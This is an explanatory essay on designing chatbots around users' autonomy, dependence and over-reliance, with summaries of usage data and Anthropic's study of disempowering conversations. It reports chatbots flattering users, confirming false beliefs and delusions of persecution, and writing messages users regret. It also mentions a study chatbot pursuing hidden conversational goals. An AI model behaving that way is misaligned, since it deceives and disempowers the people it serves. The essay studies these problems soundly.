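# Designing AI chatbots for their users: autonomy, dependence and explanation

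## What makes a chatbot human-centred?

An AI chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, by text or by voice. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Like Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, it runs on a large language model, a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Most people who talk to these chatbots are end users, who had no part in building the system and usually have no technical training. They ask for facts, have the chatbot draft letters, and discuss personal matters such as their marriages. Human-centred design means judging a chatbot by how it affects these people as well as by how many questions it answers correctly.

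### Who uses chatbots, and for what

OpenAI told reporters in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The company had announced 900 million in February. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said that about 250 million people a week speak to ChatGPT instead of typing, including dictation, in an interview that ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) summarises.

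OpenAI also publishes monthly statistics on what adults ask ChatGPT. A language model sorts a million messages a month by topic, and no person reads them. In September 2026 the largest topic was practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness), at 28.1% of messages (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Writing made up 21.4%, and looking things up about one message in five (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Programming, maths and data analysis came to only 4.6%. Work accounted for 32.2% of messages, down from 51.6% in July 2024. These numbers probably understate business use, because they leave out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent (OpenAI, 2026, *Signals individual data*). People often want help with judgement at work, too. Making decisions is the largest category of American work requests, at 21.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Americans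 use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*).

The share of chatbot conversations that seek personal advice depends heavily on who counts and how. Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) reported that an internal OpenAI document put requests for life advice at 15% of ChatGPT conversations, nearly half of them about relationships. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that an employee had passed the document to the *New York Times*. OpenAI did not release it, so outsiders cannot easily check the method. Anthropic's figure for Claude was lower. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, and found that in roughly 38,000 of the remaining 639,000, or 6%, people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives ("Should I…?"). Health and wellness made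 up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*.

The two companies' figures imply that relationship advice takes up about 7% of ChatGPT conversations and under 1% of Claude's. The gap probably reflects both different definitions and different customers, and no public data can separate the two. Companionship is rarer. In an earlier study, Anthropic classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional in purpose, and less than 0.5% as companionship or roleplay. Small shares still matter at this scale. If 0.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users had one such conversation a week, that would be six million people. A share of conversations can also understate the effect on people, since someone who asks once in a year whether to end a marriage barely registers in the count but may still act on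 the answer.

### From text to product

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They take a neural network, essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, and run an enormous amount of text through it, most of it from the web. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. With enough text, the network learns grammar, many facts and common ways to structure an argument, along with the mistakes and prejudices of the people who wrote the pages. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many of those people don't know developers used their words.

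A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant. It may follow a question with more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, then adjust it towards responses that people, or a model of people's choices, rate more highly. This second step is called preference training. In its classic form, annotators compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a separate reward model, which gives any response a score. The usual formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that an annotator would prefer the first response. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for the first response gives about 73%. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for becoming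 too different from the model they started with. Some newer methods skip the separate score and train on the pairs directly, and in others an AI system does the rating.

This stage matters a good deal because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the International AI Safety Report, improvements in AI systems increasingly come from work after the initial training. A built-in limitation is that the score captures an annotator's first impression of a response, often to someone else's problem. An annotator who compares two replies on whether to resign, for example, never finds out how the decision turned out. If annotators tend to like agreement, the training will favour it, which is one cause of the flattery that researchers call sycophancy. Ziems and colleagues also note that project managers and clients, not just annotators, often decide which values the ratings should put first.

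Developers also write rules for how the model should behave, for instance when a user mentions suicide or asks about a drug dose. Some train the model by having an AI system grade its responses against these rules. The company can also add further instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation, and users normally do not see them.

Users interact with a product that has a model inside it. The model alone keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. A memory feature saves notes and inserts them into the text the model receives next time. A search feature fetches web pages, adds their contents in the same way, and attaches links to the reply. Many models now also generate a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text produced before the answer, and the interface may show all of it, a summary or nothing. These additions make the product more useful, and they also change how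 users perceive it. Memory can make users feel that someone knows them, and a link looks like proof even if the linked page does not support the sentence.

### Why a fluent mistake is hard to see

In this process, the quality of the prose does not depend on whether the content is true. With human speakers the two are at least loosely connected, because people who do not know their subject tend to hesitate, go vague or get the terminology wrong, and listeners easily notice. A language model is trained mostly on finished prose and produces finished prose on any subject. When it invents a court case, the case has a plausible name, a year and a page number. Monteith (2026), in a review for physicians, adds that chatbots may conceal the limits of their knowledge and that very human-like dialogue can lead people to trust misinformation.

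Users cannot rely on a general sense of how clever the system is, either. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of leading systems "jagged". In early 2026, these systems could answer expert-level science questions but still miscount the objects in a picture. The specific failures have changed with newer models, but users who see a chatbot do something difficult still learn little about whether it will manage something easy.

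Better accuracy helps less than one might hope, because it also gives users less reason to check the answers. If one answer in fifty is wrong, a user who verifies every answer will on average find no error in forty-nine checks out of fifty, and will reasonably start to skip them. In 1988, the design theorist Donald Norman distinguished two gaps that a person has to cross with any machine: working out how to make it do something, and working out whether it has done what they wanted. Chatbots have nearly closed the first, since users only have to type a sentence. The second has widened, because the output is often an argument or advice in a field the user does not know.

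### ELIZA

People credited programs with understanding long before any program could write well. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist, though the program had no knowledge of anything people typed. It searched each sentence for keywords, swapped "I" for "you", and returned the result as a question, so "I am unhappy" might become "How long have you been unhappy?" If it found no keyword, it produced a stock phrase inviting the person to go on.

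Users still confided in ELIZA. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Monteith likewise describes ELIZA as a program that users often treated as human. So a very simple program can give the impression of listening, and knowing how it works only partly protects users from that impression. The stakes were low because ELIZA gave no advice, but a present-day chatbot can give the same impression and then make recommendations.

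### What human-centred design asks for

Ziems and colleagues define human-centred design as putting users' needs and experiences at the centre of every step of the design process. They list four principles: start from real people, solve the core problem instead of its symptoms, treat everything as part of a connected system, and prototype repeatedly until something works. For a language model, this means that test accuracy is no longer the final goal, and the developer also has to find out how the system affects people's learning, decisions and skills.

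Preference training goes some way towards making a chatbot human-centred, since human choices steer the model, and it is a large part of why chatbots are useful at all. But the people choosing are mostly annotators, who don't live with the consequences, and they choose between single replies. Ziems and colleagues argue that developers should consider human concerns at every stage, starting with the choice of data, and not only in a hurried round of adjustment at the end. They also observe that most end users have little influence over how these systems are developed, and that some of the people affected never use the chatbot, such as a patient whose doctor uses one to take notes.

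The approach does not settle what is good for a person. Ziems and colleagues concede that the best course depends on who is asked and how harm and benefit are defined. What a user wants now can differ from what they will be glad of in a year, and both could reasonably count as the user's need.

### One conversation about a job

A hypothetical warehouse supervisor has spent two years under a manager he cannot stand, and he asks a chatbot whether he should leave his job. The chatbot's memory feature has stored his complaints from earlier weeks. Its reply is warm, recommends resigning, gives several reasons, and adds that he can claim unemployment benefit while he looks for other work. That last statement may well be false, because in many countries a person who resigns without good cause gets no benefit or has to wait for it.

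Trust is the supervisor's attitude, the expectation that the chatbot will serve him well under uncertainty. Reliance is a behaviour, the use of the chatbot's output in a belief, a decision or an action. Either can occur without the other. He may doubt the chatbot and follow it anyway because nobody else is awake, or think highly of it and never hand in his notice. Asking people how much they trust a chatbot therefore doesn't measure how much they rely on it.

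Relying on a chatbot is not wrong in itself. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and have by then tried twice as many kinds of task. These figures show that reliance has grown, but not whether it should have. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct output and reject incorrect output. Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong or harmful, or relying on the system more than its abilities warrant. If the supervisor resigns because he is counting on the benefit, he has over-relied on a single sentence, even if he had never used a chatbot before. A colleague who has a chatbot draft forty emails a day, and reads each before sending it, may not be over-relying.

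Suppose instead that the supervisor does not resign. He returns every night for a month to go over the same grievance, stops ringing his brother, and becomes agitated when the service is down. This is emotional dependence, in which a user's need for contact with the chatbot is hard to control, crowds out other people or causes distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Monteith reports that long-term users can experience both psychological dependence and withdrawal. Everything the supervisor reads that month might be accurate, so a link to the benefit rules, which could have prevented the mistaken resignation, would not help with his dependence.

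He may also have come to believe that the chatbot cares about him. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human traits to the chatbot, while human-like design refers to the features developers add that invite such beliefs. Monteith's examples include a human name, informal language, humour, addressing the user by name, and delaying replies so that someone seems to be typing them. ELIZA had few such features beyond its name and a therapist's manner, but people anthropomorphised it anyway. Developers can remove these features, but users will still tend to anthropomorphise chatbots to some extent.

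As a rough first definition, autonomy means governing oneself by forming beliefs, judging by one's own values and acting on them. A recommendation to resign need not reduce the supervisor's autonomy, and he may have come for a push. The false statement about benefits does reduce it, because he would be choosing based on a false belief about his situation. A reply might also reduce it by giving great weight to his anger and none to his daughter's school fees, simply because he typed only about the anger.

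The reasons in the reply are of limited help to him. They are a supporting explanation, which is text that presents a case for an answer whether or not it describes how the model reached it. The stored complaints and the wording of his question may have influenced the recommendation more than any of the listed reasons. He most needs to know that the advice is based only on his account, and that he should check the point about benefits with the benefits office before acting. He would be better placed to decide if the chatbot told him both things and asked what he would live on in the meantime. That reply would also be less comforting at the end of a bad day, and an annotator comparing the two might well have preferred the original.

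## When does a chatbot support or undermine a person's autonomy?

Writers who agree that autonomy means governing oneself still disagree about what that requires. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's interactions with AI, which makes AI's effects on autonomy hard to measure. The same conversation can leave a person autonomous under one definition but not under another.

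Suppose a woman's partner has just cancelled a weekend away for the second time. She describes the row to a chatbot and asks it to write to him. The chatbot drafts a calm, well-organised message saying that his behaviour shows a pattern of disrespect and that she needs him to honour her boundaries. She doesn't normally talk like that, but she reads the draft once, thinks it's better than anything she could have written, and sends it unchanged.

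### Endorsing one's own desires

People have desires about their desires. A smoker can want a cigarette and also wish that the craving would go away. In a 1971 paper, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt called the craving a first-order desire, and the wish that a particular desire should move one to act a second-order volition. His unwilling addict takes the drug because of a desire he wishes did not move him to act, so his will is not free. A Pomona College course page describes free will in this sense as being free to will what one wants to will. Gerald Dworkin and others built an account of autonomy on the same structure. On this view, people are autonomous when they act on desires that they endorse on reflection. Philosophers call such accounts procedural because almost any desire can qualify if the person stands in the right relation to it.

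The woman can therefore have acted autonomously even though she wrote none of the message, just as people can when they send cards with someone else's verse in them. She did so if, after thinking it over, she would stand by both the message and her decision to let a chatbot write it. Sending it in a temper was not autonomous if she would rather not be a person who does that.

Critics ask why a second-order desire should represent what a person really wants, since she may never have examined that desire either. A more pressing difficulty with chatbots is that the conversation may have changed the standards she uses to judge her desires. She was disappointed about a weekend before the conversation, but now she thinks of her partner as disrespectful and, by that standard, wholeheartedly endorses the message. John Christman and others therefore look at how someone came to hold a desire as well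 as whether they hold it now. Christman's test is roughly whether she would reject the desire if she saw how she had acquired it.

### The part other people play

Feminist philosophers objected that this picture leaves the person deciding alone. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, collects many of these arguments. People learn from others how to judge for themselves, and they keep the confidence to do so partly because others take them seriously. Some relational theorists hold only that social conditions help or hinder a capacity that belongs to the individual. Marina Oshana goes further and makes social conditions part of autonomy itself. She argues that a wife who is wholly subservient to her husband lacks autonomy, even if she has reflected on her life and likes it, because he controls how she lives.

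On this view, whether the woman acted autonomously depends on facts that aren't in the message. If her partner mocks the way she argues, help with the wording may let her hold her ground for the first time in years. If she used to ring her sister after a row and now opens an app instead, she has lost a listener who knew them both and might have taken his side. Andrea Westlund, another relational theorist, ties autonomy to being ready to answer for one's commitments when someone challenges them. The partner will probably ring and ask what pattern she means, and if she has no idea what to tell him, the message wasn't fully hers, even though she sent it willingly.

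The pressure can also come from the institution around a tool. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) describes NarxCare, a system that estimates whether a patient who requests opioids may be addicted to them. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises can be labelled overprescribers, lose their licences and even be prosecuted. They have little freedom to disagree with the output, however well they understand it, and changing the wording on the screen would not restore that freedom.

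### Autonomy as a psychological need

Psychologists have mostly studied autonomy as something people experience. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed self-determination theory from the 1970s onwards, hold that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to stay motivated and well. Autonomy here means acting willingly, with a sense that the action is one's own. Competence means feeling effective, and relatedness means feeling close to others and cared for by them. Researchers usually test the theory's predictions by asking people how far their needs are met and comparing the answers with their persistence or well-being.

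Autonomy in this sense differs from independence. A person can rely on a friend willingly, or live alone and still act under pressure all day. Deci and Ryan also rank motives by how far people have made them their own, so acting out of guilt counts as less autonomous than acting because one sees the point.

A chatbot can help meet one of the three needs while undermining another, as the woman's case shows. She wanted to say something and she said it, but she may come away surer that she cannot handle such things herself. A chatbot that asked what had hurt most, and left her to write two awkward sentences, might have done more for her competence and perhaps for the relationship. The approach is weak because feelings are a poor guide to facts. If the draft misdescribes what her partner did and she believes it, she could report that all three needs are met while she acts on a mistake.

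### Autonomy within one skill

Buijsman and colleagues consider autonomy within a single domain of skill, such as diagnosis or financial advice. Autonomy in a domain requires competence, meaning the ability to make informed judgements in it, and authenticity, meaning that the values one applies are one's own. A person can lose autonomy in one domain and keep it everywhere else. They consider some losses harmless. For example, a programmer who loses some ability to code unaided, but produces better code with an assistant, may have nothing to regret. They think it is much worse to lose control over one's decisions or values.

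Their main worry about competence is that AI systems give few signs of failing, since their mistakes can be fluent. A radiologist who sees that a patient in the scanner has not held their breath knows to stop using the tool automatically and start examining it. Without such signs, people's sense of being right or wrong no longer matches how well they are doing.

Buijsman and colleagues argue that authenticity requires at least that people be able to notice when their values shift. They cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts on whether social media is good for society, some with help from a language model that the researchers had biased. Those who had the assistant moved towards its opinion, both in their posts and in the views they reported afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and only 30% when it did not.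 However, an opinion about social media is not the same as a deep value, and the researchers asked about it soon after the task. Buijsman and colleagues hypothesise that many small shifts add up to lasting, unnoticed changes in what people value, but the experiment did not test this.

For the woman, the relevant domain is how she conducts her own relationship. The chatbot had only her side of the story, and the draft contains no warning that the word "pattern" is based on two cancelled weekends. If she sends twenty such drafts in a year, she may also come to expect a partner to meet the kinds of demands they tend to contain, without having decided to expect this. It would matter more if she lost her sense of when she is being unfair than if she lost her skill at writing difficult messages.

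These accounts disagree most about people who deliberately delegate a task. Suppose the woman decides, after careful thought, that she wants a chatbot to handle every difficult conversation from now on. She easily meets Frankfurt's condition. Westlund would ask whether she can still defend what is sent in her name. Deci and Ryan could grant that she acts willingly and still expect her sense of competence to suffer. For Buijsman and colleagues, much depends on whether she can recognise a bad draft. More data would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what should count as autonomy.

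### Situational disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions are out of line with their values. They needed a definition they could apply to transcripts, which came from Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

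The researchers illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might persuade this person that the forest, home to endangered species, is degraded scrubland. It might leave the facts alone but press them, without their noticing, to rank economic needs above the environment. Or the person might see the facts clearly and care about the forest but, short of time, have the chatbot draft a public comment that misstates their position. The researchers define values as guiding principles that hold across situations, rather than passing preferences. They think each person has to discover their own values, so a chatbot that replaced a user's values with better ones would still be disempowering.

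Requiring accurate beliefs goes beyond Frankfurt's account, since a person can endorse every desire they act on and still be badly misinformed. But a "situational" account leaves out much of what relational theorists care about. Sharma and colleagues hold that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. Oshana would reply that the prisoner isn't autonomous because he lacks control over his life. Sharma and colleagues chose the situational focus partly because privacy rules limited them to single conversations, which show little of a user's wider life.

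Deference does not count as disempowerment by itself. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority. Deference disempowers people when it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that their own values would not support. Sharma and colleagues treat lost skills in the same way. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered. A lost skill matters only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them.

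The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user's values were, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare the chatbot to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Every consultation therefore has the potential for disempowerment, but actual disempowerment occurs only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own best interests. The researchers took it as evidence of actual harm when a user regretted following the chatbot or acted on a false belief.

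Under the grading rules, there is no potential for distorted action if a chatbot suggests ways to approach a hard conversation with a partner and the user picks one. Asking which of three phrasings sounds best counts as mild. Having the chatbot write a significant personal message without substantive input from the user counts as moderate, so the woman's request would probably be flagged. Sixty messages in which the chatbot writes someone's dating profile and texts, and predicts how the other person will react, count as severe. The transcript seldom shows whether the user would endorse the message on reflection, and some flagged users will have acted quite autonomously by Frankfurt's standard. The rules also produce some odd results. For example, submitting a chatbot's essay counts if it is for an ethics course but not if it is for a science course, because the science topic involves no values.

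### How the researchers graded the conversations

The sample was 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, a week in which about 62% of conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with negligible relevance, such as requests for code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, or about 7%.

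Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three covered the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. The other four covered "amplifying factors", which are not disempowerment themselves but might make it more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it for daily functioning, and vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The model followed instructions to weigh how often a behaviour occurred, how high the stakes were, how confidently the chatbot spoke and whether the user pushed back. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs of actual harm. Software then grouped descriptions of similar conversations, and a model summarised each group so that researchers could study the patterns without reading anyone's messages.

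To check the grades, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus matched the human exactly on 74% of them and came within one level on 96%. The 96% is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on a four-level scale a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except severe. The researchers also ran the full grading on 5,000 conversations from a different sample and found that the screening model had discarded about 12% of those graded moderate or severe on any scale. If it missed a similar share in the main sample, the true rates are slightly higher than the published ones.

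### How often it happened

The figures below combine the paper with Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 245 | about 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | about 1 in 2,100 (0.048%) |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | about 1 in 113 | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 (0.018%) |

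Distorted belief was the most common kind of distortion at the severe level, but at the moderate level distorted action was about twice as common as either of the others. Severe vulnerability was more common than any kind of severe distortion, occurring in about one conversation in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a hundred million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted belief and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

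The potential for distortion varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (the figure is closer to 9.5% in the chart in Anthropic's summary). The share was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for some 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses a chatbot mainly to talk about their marriage. Potential also rose with the amplifying factors, but this correlation cannot show that vulnerability or attachment caused the increase.

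The chatbot distorted users' beliefs much more often by agreeing with what they already suspected, sometimes in capitals ("CONFIRMED"), than by inventing claims. These beliefs were most often about what a third person thought or felt. In the severe cases, the chatbot endorsed stories of persecution or of a divine mission, and users built on each endorsement. Distorted value judgements usually involved a verdict on someone's character, such as calling a partner toxic. When the chatbot distorted users' actions, it usually did so by writing a complete script, most often about a personal relationship, so the woman's message is a typical case. Users nearly always asked for these responses. Anthropic concludes that users gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with this rather than pushing them.

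Among users who were actually harmed, those who had sent Claude's words to a lover or relative often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Those who had adopted a false belief mostly kept believing it, even after ending relationships or losing money over it. The paper found signs of actual harm in roughly one in ten of the conversations flagged for distorted belief and about one in fifty of those flagged for distorted action. The great majority of flagged conversations contain no evidence of harm, although a user who regretted a message a week later would have had little reason to tell the chatbot.

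### Approval ratings and the preference model

Claude.ai users can mark a reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues graded more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and compared the share of thumbs up. The share was above average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. It was much lower than average in conversations with signs that the user's actions had actually been distorted. It was again above average where a user had adopted a false belief, which fits the finding that these users seldom realised it.

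This finding supports only limited conclusions. Users who have just expressed regret will give low ratings almost by definition. The researchers treated each rating as a verdict on the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply, so the data do not show that people prefer the distorting answer. A person in distress might be grateful for any patient listener. The researchers did find the same pattern within each topic, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that personal conversations get higher ratings than coding ones. At a minimum, a developer cannot detect this problem from users' approval at the time. Experiments that compare flattering and less flattering replies are better evidence of what people prefer.

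Training on approval could lead a model to produce more of these conversations. To test this, the researchers examined a preference model, also called a reward model. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. For each conversation, they drew 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had Claude Opus 4.5 judge whether each reply supported disempowerment, for instance by answering a moral question outright when it could have asked what the user valued. They then selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from a growing number of replies. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, their share among those selected should rise as the number of replies to choose from grew.

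Selecting replies with Anthropic's preference model, which developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, hardly changed the share in either direction. This is better than the approval ratings suggested it might be, but it also means that this part of the training would do little to remove the problem. The test was fairly weak, because the prompts were artificial and Opus sometimes gave different verdicts on apparently equivalent replies. Picking the best of 32 replies also puts far less pressure on a model than full training does.

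### How far to trust the figures

Anthropic supplied the data, the product and the grader, and outsiders cannot rerun the analysis because they don't have access to the conversations. Bengio and colleagues describe this lack of access as a general obstacle to independent research on autonomy. The results are unflattering to Anthropic, which makes them somewhat more credible, and the researchers published their grading instructions so that others can apply them elsewhere. Until another company does so, the rates cover only one week of Claude use, with models that are now at least a year old.

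Using one Claude model to grade the replies of others is a further weakness, because the grader may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the reply and so miss them. For the rarest results, false alarms are just as serious a problem. The grader flagged actually distorted action in about 1.8 conversations per 10,000, so one false alarm per 10,000 would account for more than half of these cases. The researchers had only a handful of genuine examples to check this grader against. They argue that a grader prone to false alarms would have produced many obvious ones during development, which is reasonable but informal. They call their figures for actual harm a probable lower bound, but that holds only if false alarms are rare. They never found a genuine example of distorted value judgements to test the grader on, so its failure to find any in the main sample is very weak evidence that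 there were none.

The study looked at each transcript on its own, so it cannot show what happened afterwards. The woman might have deleted the draft, or laughed about it with her partner that evening. Someone else might have relied a little less on their own judgement in each of a hundred conversations, none of which looked alarming. The scales also run only from "none" to "severe", so a conversation that helped someone leave a violent partner or understand a diagnosis scores the same as one about a recipe. The study therefore cannot show whether chatbots support autonomy more often than they undermine it.

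Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential to undermine autonomy rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June. However, the rise took several months, and a change of model alone should have produced a sudden jump. Users also brought more personal topics, but this explains at most part of the rise, because the rates went up within those topics too. People may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as models made fewer plain errors, users may have rated fewer conversations about failed code, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the rated ones. The researchers could not separate these explanations, so the trend is poor evidence that newer models are worse for autonomy.

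### Work since the study

Sharma and colleagues presented *Who's in Charge?* as a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They had called for interviews, studies that follow people over time and randomised trials, but little of that has appeared yet. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) starts from education, with a list its author had already made of things people should learn about AI. The author later matched the list to Sharma and colleagues' categories. The lessons fitted distorted beliefs, values and actions fairly well, but fitted attachment and dependence much less well. The author suggests this is because the list covers mistakes people make when using AI and largely leaves out how they relate to it emotionally. The author thought teaching people how the technology works was most likely to stop them treating it as an authority or a partner, but knew of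 no evidence that it does.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) studied who controls a conversation, deliberately leaving autonomy aside. For a month, 22 adults talked to a companion chatbot called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation. Some felt pushed when Day kept probing a subject, and felt that it had taken over when it changed the subject. They also pushed back and set limits, so control moved back and forth from turn to turn, which is hard to see in a single grade for a whole transcript. In interviews at the end, the researchers revealed Day's instructions and the profiles it had built of each person, which left some participants feeling empowered and others disenchanted.

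## How can we tell whether people rely on a chatbot too much?

Psychologists and engineers studied over-reliance for decades before chatbots existed, mainly in people who supervised machines at work. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley had named the first failure misuse (relying on automation too much) and the second disuse (rejecting what it can do). Researchers also describe automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information. Someone with this bias may follow a wrong instruction, or miss a problem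 because no alarm went off.

Lee and See argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the machine can do, rather than simply more trust. They also wanted trust to be specific, varying between functions and with the circumstances. A person who trusts a chatbot equally on recipes and on benefit law may trust it about the right amount on average but the wrong amount on each subject.

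### Why agreement is a poor measure

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of a person's final answers that match the machine's. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that it counts people who already had the same answer and so may not have relied on the machine at all. They therefore have people answer, see the advice and answer again. They count only the cases in which the person's first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right, and calculate two ratios:

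**Relative AI reliance** = times the person switches to correct advice ÷ times the person starts out wrong and the advice is correct

**Relative self-reliance** = times the person keeps a correct answer ÷ times the person starts out right and the advice is wrong

A low score on relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and a low score on relative self-reliance means over-reliance.

Suppose Marta and Joel each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with a chatbot that is right on 80. On their own, each is right on 70. Each agrees with the chatbot from the start on 70 questions (60 where both are right and 10 where both are wrong) and keeps those answers. In the other 30, the chatbot is right on 20 and the person on 10.

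| | Marta | Joel |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the chatbot's answer when it is right | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Switches to the chatbot's answer when it is wrong | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Relative AI reliance | 90% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 20% |
| Correct final answers | 86 | 74 |

Marta and Joel both agree with the chatbot 90% of the time, and both switch to its answer in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so neither their agreement rate nor the "switch fraction" that many researchers report distinguishes them. Yet Marta does better than the chatbot alone, while Joel does worse than if he had accepted everything it wrote. Because he over-relies and under-relies in the same session, a general warning to be more sceptical could easily lead him to lose as many right answers as he gained.

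*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, ten of which used these ratios or close variants. Another ten used an older approach, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person already had the same wrong answer. By that count, Marta over-relied on the chatbot in 12 of the 20 cases where it was wrong, although it changed her mind in only two.

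Leaving out cases where the user and the chatbot agree from the start makes sense for measuring influence on answers, but it is a serious drawback with chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with what users already suspected. If a user starts out wrong, the chatbot agrees, and the user ends up certain of the wrong answer, neither ratio changes. To detect this, researchers also have to ask people how confident they are before and after the advice.

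Real users may resemble Joel more than Marta, at least on hard questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test on 122 questions researchers had set aside for people because confidence in the AI's answer was low. People adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

### Bad judgement and bad luck

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They think it is a mistake to judge reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right, because someone who follows advice that is right 99 times in 100 has not reasoned badly the one time it is wrong. They also separate how often a person sides with the machine when the two disagree from how well the person judges when to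 do so.

Whether Joel relies on the chatbot too little depends on the clues in the questions. If there are enough clues to reveal every mistake the chatbot makes, the ideal user sides with it in 20 of the 30 disagreements. Joel did the same, so he relies on it the right amount and loses marks only because he picks the wrong occasions. If there are no clues, the ideal user always sides with the chatbot, because it is right in two disagreements out of three, and Joel under-relies. Telling users how accurate a chatbot is can correct how often they follow it but may do little to help them spot a particular mistake.

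Someone who spots an AI's mistake may still not know the right answer. In an example from *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), two people can always tell whether an AI has classified an image correctly, and they reject its mistakes. Their reliance is equally appropriate by the usual definition, but one gets 82% of the images right and the other 55%, because they do different things after rejecting the AI's answer.

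### What changes in a conversation

All these measures assume a question with a known answer and a recommendation that the person either accepts or rejects. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that these assumptions do not hold for chatbots. The warehouse supervisor's question about whether to resign had no known correct answer. He did not record a first answer of his own, and may not have had one. The reply contained a recommendation, several reasons and a claim about unemployment benefit. He might reject the recommendation but remember the claim, so a single yes or no could not show how far he relied on the reply. If he had talked it over with the chatbot for an hour, it might also have influenced which options he considered.

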